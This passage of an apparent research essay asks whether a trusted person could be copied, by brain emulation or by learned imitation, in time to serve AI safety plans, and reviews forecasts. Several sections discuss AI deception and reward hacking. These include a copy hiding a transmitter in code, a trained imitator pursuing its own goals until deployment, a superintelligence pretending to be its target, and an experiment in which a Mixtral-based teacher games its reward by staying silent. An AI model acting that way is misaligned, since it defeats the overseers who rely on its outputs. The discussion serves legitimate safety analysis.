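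Neuroscientists don't yet know which features of a brain they can safely ignore when copying it, whereas someone copying a vinyl record knows that the music is in the groove and not on the label. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, experts disagree about whether a model of neurons and synapses would be enough or whether the model would also have to include individual molecules.

### Preserving, scanning and tracing

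The best scanning methods work only on dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sees little prospect of scanning a living brain instead. Telling synapses apart takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres, but MRI resolves only about 100,000 nanometres, and the light microscopes that resolve 1,000 nanometres reach only a millimetre deep. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists freezing in liquid nitrogen among the preservation methods that technologists are exploring. Whichever method they use, technicians get one attempt, because the brain will already be in pieces if they later learn that they should have stained it for another protein.

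Zanichelli and colleagues compare progress across five species. In the table, "wiring" means a map detailed enough to show synapses, and "activity" means recordings that can distinguish individual neurons.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten maps | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
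| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients |

Even the human sample is mostly unchecked. Researchers had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

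Electron microscopes produced nearly all these maps. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for a single fly, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). By the memo's estimate, imaging a human brain would take one electron microscope 190,000 years and cost around $100 billion. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells to about 20 times its original size, which makes the synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. The memo's estimate for this method with faster optics is 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, but those optics don't yet achieve the necessary resolution.

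Software then has to follow each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct these mistakes. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the corrections take 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. AI is improving this step fastest. Google's PATHFINDER program, which was trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognise what real ones look like, cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a combination of proteins that shows up under the microscope as its own colour.

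The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 for small animals mapped recently. Schons calculates that the cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent for a complete human map to cost a billion dollars.

### Why the wiring isn't enough

Biologists published the first map of the worm's wiring in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a computer model that does everything a worm does. One of the most advanced, BAAIWorm, represents 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. Its builders could check only five of their model neurons against electrical measurements from real ones. The model can't learn, and it doesn't copy any individual worm.

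A wiring map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong those synapses are. Suppose one neuron has five synapses onto another, which fires when its total input reaches 8 units. The first neuron can make the second fire by itself if each synapse delivers 2 units, but not if each delivers 1. The map would look the same in both cases. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists other quantities missing from the map, such as the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

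Neurons also communicate without synapses. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes the wiring map didn't predict, because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm can make more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes them.

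Recordings of activity could in principle supply the missing numbers, since modellers can adjust a model until it behaves like the recording. One of the largest worm datasets covers about 60 animals for 16 minutes each, with fewer than two measurements per second. Ideally, the recording and the wiring would come from the same animal, because 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, even when their genes are nearly identical. A copy of a particular person would have to capture differences like these.

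Schons considers the worm an unfair test of brain copying. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, so its neurons are harder to follow under a microscope than those of some animals with far bigger brains.

Flies have given better results. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model from a fly's complete wiring. They gave every neuron the same settings and scaled the strength of all the connections by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to those that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. This is strong evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour. But most of the model's neurons were silent during the test, and Mineault points out that flies are a favourable case, because their wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and determines much of what they do, whereas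 the mammalian cortex relies more on learning.

Some virtual flies have attracted more attention than they deserve. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls it "very much a work-in-progress". After Google and its partners released the male fly's wiring in September, hobbyists had virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that the fly in one popular video had trained on a single song and barely used what it saw. In other demonstrations, a flexible program trained on top of the wiring produced most of the behaviour, so those flies were learned imitators rather than copies of a brain.

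Zebrafish larvae may soon provide a better test. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring and activity of one larva's brain. With enough datasets like this, researchers could learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. A human emulation would depend on such predictions because current methods can't record every neuron in a human brain. Doing so 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements per second, while the best current recordings, in mice, produce about 20 million.

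### Running the model and giving it a body

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They took around ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has.

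*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a more realistic model would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to store the state of all the synapses in memory. Renting them would cost $40,000 an hour, and the copy could think at most about five times as fast as a person. At that speed, the thinking a person does in an hour would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. A safety plan that needed thousands of copies of one researcher would be extremely expensive.

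The model also needs inputs and outputs. For a copy that works by text, engineers would have to convert words on a screen into the signals her eyes would have sent, and convert the signals to her fingers into keystrokes. Hormones and other signals from the body also affect the brain, so they would need to simulate at least part of the body. The body plays a large role in flies. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map of a fly's whole nervous system that challenges the idea of central control. If anything similar is true of people, a model of the brain alone would behave like somebody with a serious injury.

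### Whether an emulation could be perfect

A scan captures the target at one moment, so even an ideal emulation would copy her only as she was then. Because the scan destroys her brain, nobody could later ask her and the copy the same question. Judges would have to rely on old records and her friends' memories. An imitator designed to query the target when it is unsure could no longer do so.

A perfect copy only has to match the probabilities of what the original might think and do. Chance events in individual cells would soon lead it to different thoughts from those she would have had, but it could still match those probabilities if the random noise were the right size. If engineers left the noise out to save computing time, the copy might become too consistent, as the digital twins were.

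Errors that always shift behaviour in the same direction are much worse. Suppose the target is impatient in 10% of her messages, and a slightly wrong model of how neurons respond to a stress hormone raises this to 13% in the copy. After about 1,000 messages from the copy, the odds that they aren't hers reach 100 to 1. If the error grows until the copy is impatient in 16% of its messages, about 270 are enough.

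The memo gives a good reason to expect a copy's errors to grow. It distinguishes how neurons pass on signals, over milliseconds, from how they change, over hours and days. Signalling seems robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules of change seem much more delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, sleep deprivation badly impairs memory, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. A copy with slightly wrong rules might talk normally on its first day but gradually become a different person. According to the memo, it is quite possible that the copy would be "effectively drunk or insane".

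These rules are also the hardest to measure. Researchers would need to watch individual synapses in an intact brain for days, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue, so each brain gives only one snapshot. Most models so far therefore leave learning out. A copy that couldn't learn might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is too short for a plan that needs a full day of research.

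Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to fill the gaps. A generic emulation might think like a human without thinking like anyone in particular. But if most differences between people are in their wiring, as the memo suggests, neuroscientists could work out the rules of brain change once and apply them to everyone. Copying a specific person would then mostly require scanning that person's brain.

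### Whether emulation could come before superintelligence

The argument against emulation arriving before superintelligence is that it requires physical work that even a very intelligent AI couldn't skip. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks. A cautious team would also scan and emulate at least one mouse before risking a human brain. Even in the memo's scenario, where an AI with human-level abilities arrives tomorrow and takes over the analysis, a human emulation would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year.

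Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to brain emulation. Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars.

Recent progress in brain mapping is the best argument on the other side. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, estimated that a map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that correcting it by hand would alone cost $7–21 billion. At the time, Schons found the idea of human emulation absurd. He now thinks better tracing software, expansion microscopy and coloured neurons could deliver the mouse map in about five years for $100 million. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human emulation to happen eventually, though it is probably still decades away. AI could also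 speed up the modelling by learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. According to the memo, emulation could also come much sooner with the hundreds of billions of dollars that now go to AI, but nobody is likely to spend that much on it.

Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Suppose tracing takes eight years of a ten-year project and laboratory work takes the other two. Software that traces 80 times faster cuts the total to 2.1 years, and instant tracing would save only another five weeks.

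Research on emulation could also hasten superintelligence. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving only part of the problem would be quite bad, because AI developers could use neuroscientists' findings long before anyone could emulate a whole brain. The memo estimates that this effect is tiny, with $100 million of spending on emulation bringing advanced AI forward by about a day. Its most hopeful scenario is a worldwide halt to AI development that lasts long enough for emulation to catch up.

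Brain emulation will probably come too late for the safety plans, but that doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that copying a person requires superintelligence. Emulation mainly requires better measurements, many microscopes and a good theory of single neurons. According to the memo, working out that theory will require AI close to the human level, which is far short of superintelligence. If governments halted AI development at that point, a person could be copied before superintelligence exists.

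### Brain recordings as training data

Developers could also help train an ordinary imitator with recordings from a living brain, which might reveal some of what the imitator otherwise has to guess. The target in the earlier example is tired on one morning in ten, and she sends curt replies 90% of the time when tired and 10% of the time otherwise. A learner that doesn't know her mood has an average penalty of at least 0.47 on her first reply of the day. If a recording showed whether she was tired, the minimum would fall to 0.33, and the learner could work out directly how she writes in each mood. The finished copy wouldn't need a brain scanner, because it could pick its own mood each morning.

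The largest project of this kind is only beginning. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on it. The project will combine MRI, which will track blood flow and oxygen, with a method that detects the brain's magnetic fields. It is unclear whether the project is feasible and how useful the model will be to science.

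Such recordings blur together the activity of thousands or millions of neurons. They might show that someone is tired or surprised, but they are unlikely to reveal a memory that never came to mind in the scanner. Even if recordings were much sharper, a very large number might be needed. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on the neural activity of 284 worms and could predict that activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Imitating a person is easier in one respect, because the imitator only needs the right probabilities for what she does and can ignore neural activity that never affects her behaviour.

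A working emulation would provide far richer training data than a living person could. Developers could put it in any situation they liked, reset it and try again. They could also use the activity inside each part of the simulated brain, which carries far more information per second than words do, to train a network that needs less computation. The memo's guess is that this could work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. It expresses much less confidence about how her beliefs and memories would develop over years, because the emulation might have to live through those years to produce the examples. That would be slow and expensive, and it could be cruel if the emulation has experiences of its own.

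## Whether an imperfect copy would be enough

Nobody is close to copying a person exactly, either by learning from records or by scanning a brain. Safety plans might still work with an inexact copy if its errors were harmless, so the kind of errors matters more than how many there are.

How much better than chance a judge can tell a copy from the real person is a poor measure of the copy's safety. A copy that signs off with "Cheers" slightly too often is harmless, yet it is thousands of times easier to detect than a copy that sabotages one message in a million.

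### Kinds of error

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky considers three ways a copy could be nearly right. One is that its outputs might be almost identical to the target's. Suppose the target would write a 10,000-character program to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the copy's version differs in 50 characters. The programs are 99.5% the same, but 50 well-chosen characters might be enough to start a hidden transmitter. Yudkowsky expects this kind of similarity to offer very little protection against a clever adversary.

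An imperfect copy might behave "exactly like Paul Christiano but 5 IQ points dumber". Yudkowsky thinks this would be fairly safe, because a slightly less intelligent Christiano has no more reason than the real one to hide a transmitter. But developers would have to know that lower intelligence was the copy's only flaw.

Finally, the copy might be good enough that people can't tell it from a human. This guarantees nothing about properties that people can't detect, and Yudkowsky thinks those include many lethal properties.

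The hidden transmitter is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can test whether a program does X, such as solving the cube, but not whether it does only X. Training that rewards X therefore doesn't discourage hidden extra behaviour, and an inexact copy might do extra things that the target never would.

The errors researchers have found so far look more like differences in personality and opinion than a slight loss of ability. One author's friends noticed that an imitation overused the author's habits and didn't push back when provoked, and digital twins expressed more partisan views than the people they copied. For safety research, a copy that was as clever as the person but less willing to object would be worse than a less clever one that still objected.

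Christiano accepts imperfect copies. He expects them to "mess up all over the place", and wants a scheme in which being much less capable than the target doesn't make them dangerous. To keep them safe, he relies on the smarter overseer and the search for dangerous situations that he described to Yudkowsky in 2018. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the standard he has in mind, which is that a model should do well on average and never behave unacceptably. Never behaving unacceptably is still very demanding, even though the model doesn't have to match anybody.

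### Choosing which errors to prefer

A system that can't match its target will make some mistakes, and training it only to imitate may favour the worse ones. Christiano's example in Arbital's *Against mimicry* is a robot learning to stack blocks by copying a woman. She stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over exactly as she does, so imitation alone may favour knocking them over.

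By most measures of similarity, the robot imitates her best by failing every time. She fails in 5% of trials, so a robot that always fails matches her that often, while one that always stacks slowly never does. Each failure gives a judge ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence that they are watching the robot. One slow success proves it, because she never stacks slowly. The usual training penalty can't favour slow stacking over failure, because it is infinite for any robot that never succeeds in three seconds.

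Her employer would prefer the slow robot, even though it does something she never does. Similarly, if a copy of a researcher couldn't think as fast as she does, it might resemble her most closely by always working the way she does on a bad day. Christiano concludes that developers can't promise that an imperfect copy will never do anything the target wouldn't, and that they shouldn't want to.

His fallback is to have the system maximise a reward or a rating. Developers could work out what the person is trying to achieve and reward the system for achieving it, or have a rater score how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. The system would then stack the blocks, but the X-and-only-X problem would return, because raters can only score what they notice.

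In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth advises developers to train the copy from scratch instead of fine-tuning a huge general model, so that if something goes wrong, the copy probably won't start out much smarter than the target. But the copy would then lack what a general model has learned from other people, and one person's records may be far too few to replace it.

### Whether a good imitator is safe

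Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans probably wouldn't cause extinction, because that would make it a terrible imitation. One objection is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule and seize power to make sure it succeeds. They reply that records of human behaviour would be strong evidence against that rule, because even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't try to take over the world to make sure the paper is good.

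A more worrying objection is that training might produce a system with its own goals that imitates people only until developers start using it. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so such a system would not need to account for anything after the current prediction. It would also need a component that predicts what a human would do. During training, the part with its own goals would only approve that component's predictions, which would not make them more accurate. Further training should therefore gradually remove that part or put it to better use.

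Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the second reason depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. The first reason may also be weaker for language models, which learn from text that describes how developers train and use AI. Such a model has the information needed to plan beyond the current prediction, although the prediction task alone does little to encourage such planning.

Their appeal to history, that no human has ever controlled all of humanity, is less convincing because no human has ever had the means to. We therefore can't tell from history how many people would refuse the chance. A contributor to the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people, and therefore good imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. It is much safer to assume that few people would choose extinction, since it would kill their own families. But a copy could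 be a tyrant without causing extinction, so developers would need to trust the particular person they copied.

The most serious gap in the argument is the premise that an advanced imitator will imitate people well. It might do so in familiar situations but go wrong in one that nobody has faced. Cohen and Hutter helped write a paper that explains how this could happen and reports an experiment.

### How rewards exploit an imitator's doubts

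When developers use rewards to turn a text predictor into a chatbot, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the original predictor, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the rewards from producing bizarre behaviour. If the original predictor were an exact copy of a trusted person, the penalty would be a strong safeguard, because anything she would never do would have zero probability and the penalty for doing it would be infinite.

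*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the safeguard fails when the predictor has only her records to learn from. For any model of her that fits the records, there is another that fits them equally well, in which she behaves as usual until something unprecedented happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. The records can't rule out this second model because they don't contain the unprecedented event.

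Suppose it takes 30 extra bits to describe the change in her behaviour. A predictor that favours short descriptions would make the model with the change about a billion times less likely than the model without it, so a copy that only imitated her would almost never behave that way. But a system trained for reward can settle on the changed behaviour, and the penalty is only about 21 nats (30 × ln 2), however long the behaviour continues. Extra records barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

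The theorem applies to an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so the researchers also tested a real language model, Mixtral. Mixtral played a student. A second system, which began as a copy of Mixtral, played the teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers set a limit of either 10 or 20 nats on how far the teacher could depart from Mixtral's own behaviour over a whole conversation.

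The teacher learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the program that scored the replies counted the silence as neutral and gave half marks. Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, and further silence added almost no penalty. GPT-3.5 rated conversations from the original Mixtral teacher above those from the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons.

A limit of 10 nats permits behaviour to which Mixtral assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". Mixtral had assigned this inhuman behaviour too high a probability, and training for reward produced it. The behaviour was only rude, and today's systems are too weak to test the theorem fully. Still, the result suggests that an imperfect copy could be fairly safe by itself and become unsafe once developers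 train it to be more useful.

The paper proposes instead using the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2021, which requests the person's help when its leading models make different predictions. If one of those models is correct, the imitator assigns zero probability to anything she would never do, so there is nothing for reward optimization to exploit. Its typical error is to stop and request help, which is much safer than acting wrongly. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and a system that could do only what she might do would probably be less capable.

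### Replacing people one at a time

Roko's argument in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* assumes copies so close to their originals that even a detector with enormous computing power can't tell them apart. The argument then replaces everyone in power with such copies, one at a time, starting with the president of the United States. If a replacement made a detectable difference to the world, the copy would have failed the test. So a world run by copies should turn out just as it would have under the originals.

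Roko defines a safe AI as one that produces the same range of outcomes as human government would. A stronger version replaces the best possible team of up to 10 billion people, which could achieve far more than any existing government. Roko considers this kind of organisation of copies a superintelligence, though each copy is only as capable as a person.

The argument works for exact copies, but tiny errors can add up. Suppose each replacement shifts the probability of a war by 0.001, too little for the detector to notice. If the shifts are all upward, 500 replacements could raise the probability by 0.5. Copies made by the same method might well share a bias, such as being slow to object. One commenter compared the danger to adding grains of sand to a pile until it collapses. Roko replied that piles of sand from the same well-mixed batch all behave alike, but this comparison holds only if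 the copies are like the people they replace.

The commenter who compared Roko's test to one for bank tellers added that a test can't distinguish a limited system from one that is hiding its ability. If a bank advertises for tellers at a local college and on a private forum for brilliant con artists, its honesty test is almost useless, because the con artists will act like students until they have the money. Similarly, training powerful enough to produce a superintelligence might produce one that pretends to be the target.

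Roko proposes using the smallest model that can imitate the person, so that it has little capacity for anything else. This could limit hidden abilities, but a model as capable as a human could still have bad intentions. Roko also expects developers to train these copies on data from an AI that is already slightly superhuman. Such an AI would be well short of superintelligence, but developers would need to be able to trust this more powerful system before they had the copy.

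### Which uses need exactness

A close likeness may be enough when people can check the work and undo mistakes. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into two parts. One is that people find it hard to tell good outputs from bad ones, and the other is preventing rare catastrophes. If a copy only comments on research plans, preventing rare catastrophes matters much less. If it finds 70 of the 100 flaws the target would have found, and people check each one, it has saved the target a lot of work. This holds only if nobody assumes a plan is safe because the copy found no other flaws.

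Longer projects need a closer match, because a researcher learns as she works. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model with fixed parameters can't reproduce this learning. A model that had never encountered linear algebra couldn't build on the subject as a person could after months of study, even with textbooks in its input. Some commenters thought a model could get round this by writing good notes to itself. Developers could also add a separate method of learning, but then imitation would no longer be a reason to trust what the copy became.

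A copy needs to be most accurate when it has power that nobody can easily take back. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers an AI that could do most alignment research by itself, and that developers train for about ten rounds to act exactly like a particular researcher. It wouldn't matter if this AI had the wrong sense of humour, but it would have to share the researcher's judgement about when to stop and whom to obey, even in situations that its training never covered.

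Yudkowsky's claim that exact imitation requires a superintelligence therefore doesn't rule out the modest uses, and today's models may already be good enough for some of them. But if people check everything a copy does, it matters much less who was copied, and a stronger general model might do better. Copying a trusted person is most valuable when thousands of fast copies have to work unchecked, but small errors are also most dangerous then.

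## When it might be possible

A date for the first perfect copy means little unless the forecaster specifies whom the copy must fool, for how long, and what tools those people can use to detect it. AI has already met the easiest standard, fooling strangers in a short chat. The strictest standard is an exact copy, which nobody could confirm even if one existed. Public forecasts cover brain emulation and harder versions of the test with strangers, but there appear to be none for a learned copy of a specific person that fools friends, briefly or for months, or evades the best available detector.

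### Fooling strangers

GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute chats, and models also passed in a replication with 15-minute chats, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Forecasters have mostly asked about longer tests with more determined judges. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake was $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

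*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets rules under which three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. Each judge then decides which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people.

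The ranking depends heavily on luck. Even if a computer were so convincing that the judges ranked the candidates at random, it would pass only 9 times in 16, because it has to match or beat two real people. The rules require at least three trials, which helps, but they don't specify how to combine the results.

In October 2025, 525 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the bet, in answer to Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). A month later, a related market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, stood at only 52% (listed on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*).

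A similar question is Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Adversarial" means the judges try to expose the AI and the human participants try to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the people, so with five people it needs to beat only the least convincing one. In October 2025, the estimate from 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

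In May 2026, the average prediction on Manifold's *AGI When?* for when an AI could pass a high-quality adversarial test was 2046. According to a trader's earlier comment, the average was then 2031. AI improved greatly in between, so the later date probably reflects doubts that anyone will hold the test. Another trader knew of no planned tests, and a third predicted that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as much as passing would require.

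None of these forecasts is about a specific person. Kurzweil's rules exclude that, because the judges must not know the human participants, even by reputation. Every candidate may also invent a life history, so a machine could win the bet without resembling any real person.

### Fooling friends and detectors

The next standard to be met is probably fooling friends for a few minutes. In the largest test with friends, the best imitation passed less often than the real person, but it ran on a small model from 2024. Fine-tuning one of today's best models on the same messages might close most of the gap, perhaps as early as 2027 if somebody tries. This is a guess, and there is no published forecast to compare it with.

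Fooling friends for months is much harder, because small differences add up and the copy has to keep track of everything that happens. The test also takes months, however good the AI is. A six-month test that started on 1 January 2027 would end in July, by which time some forecasters expect AI to be better at AI research than any human team.

The best available detector sets a standard that rises over time, because the advances that improve imitations also improve detectors. A forecaster would therefore have to specify a detector and what data it is given. Nobody seems to have posed a question of this kind, but one could ask whether, by 2030, a copy will exist that no program available that year can tell from the target, given 1,000 messages from each.

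### Exactness and brain emulation

There is no forecast for an exact learned imitation either, and one would be hard to settle because researchers can't measure a person's probabilities in situations that occur only once. The closest forecasts are about brain emulation. In October 2025, 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) estimated November 2073. That emulation need not behave like any particular person.

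Neuroscientists expect brain uploading to take longer. In a survey of 312 of them, the median estimates were about 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, BroBible's *Neuroscientists Think We Will Be Able To Upload Our Brain* reports. They were also unsure whether a preserved brain keeps what a copy would need. Their median estimate of the chance that someone could extract memories from one was around 40%, according to Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead*.

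Two Manifold markets do concern a specific person. *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded* resolves when a reputable institution announces that it has uploaded an individual's mind, including their memories and personality. The market gave a 34% chance of this by 2040 and an 11% chance that it never happens, but only six people had traded, so these figures are very weak evidence. The other market's criteria suggest checking the upload for memories that only that individual has. This would be a good way to tell a brain copy from an imitation trained on records, which can't contain such memories. But an upload could pass the check and still be much more impatient than the original, so even this market requires much less than a perfect copy of someone's behaviour.

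### When superintelligence might arrive

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that many forecasters brought their dates for superintelligence forward in November 2026, some to 2027. The main cause was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

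Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI.

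The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brings together Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and the more sceptical Ege Erdil. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification. The panel of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most distant dates.

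| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every desk job | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
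| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |

The panel's milestone is easier than the others, but its date is the latest, partly because the panel answered six months before METR's report. The panel also underestimated recent progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours.

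Such underestimates are common. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move the panel's date earlier, but only a weak reason to move the date for imitating a person, because the forecasts were about AI's general abilities.

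There are also good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is weak evidence of how soon AI would master fields where data is hard to collect. He also suspects that much of Anthropic's progress came from extra computing power for experiments. Staff at Anthropic had reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep the latest models, and Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

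Brain emulation comes last whichever forecaster is right, since Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation and the panel's 2050 are both well before 2073 or 2125. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, forecasters gave a 1.5% chance that emulation would produce the first human-level digital intelligence. On a question by Aldred (2024), the forecast in November 2025 was a 1% chance that anyone will have uploaded a human mind by five years after AGI arrives. An upload before AGI would also count, so forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that uploading would come first.

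Whether learned imitation can copy a person before superintelligence exists depends on how strict the test is. A copy that fools the person's friends for a few minutes could easily come first. If the faster forecasts of superintelligence are right, a copy that could fool them for months would have to arrive within a year or two to come first, and nobody is known to be working on that test.

### Why the two dates are linked

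AI that speeds up research would bring superintelligence closer, but it would also speed up work on imitation and brain scanning, so both dates would move. Suppose that at today's pace superintelligence is three years of research away and a very good imitation is ten. If AI doubles the pace of both, superintelligence still arrives first, after one and a half years, and the imitation arrives after five.

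Superintelligence might greatly speed up research on imitating a person. If that research would otherwise take ten years, and superintelligence arrived after three and made it 20 times as fast, the remaining seven years of work would take about four months. A good imitation might therefore follow soon after superintelligence, which would be too late for a plan that needs the copies before superintelligence exists.

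Some of the work can't go faster, such as growing neurons or collecting new records from the target. The 1% forecast for uploading within five years of AGI suggests that forecasters expect such delays to matter, or don't expect AGI to speed up neuroscience much.

Imitation may have its best chance of coming first if there is a gap between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. An AI could be superhuman at AI research but ordinary at law, medicine and physics. It wouldn't be a superintelligence, but it might invent a way to learn a person's habits from far fewer messages. The gap could last only a few months if Lifland and colleagues are right, or years if Tadepalli's sceptics are right that other fields need data that is slow to collect. But slow data collection could also hold back imitation, because one person's records contain little data and grow slowly.

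Developers would also have to trust the AI researcher to build an honest copy. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system. Needing to trust it is a weaker form of the circularity Yudkowsky described in 2018, since the system would be superhuman in one field instead of nearly all of them. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope he describes in his interview with Patel is that general AI models trained in data centres will solve this problem while they are rapidly improving one another.

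### Two readings of the trend

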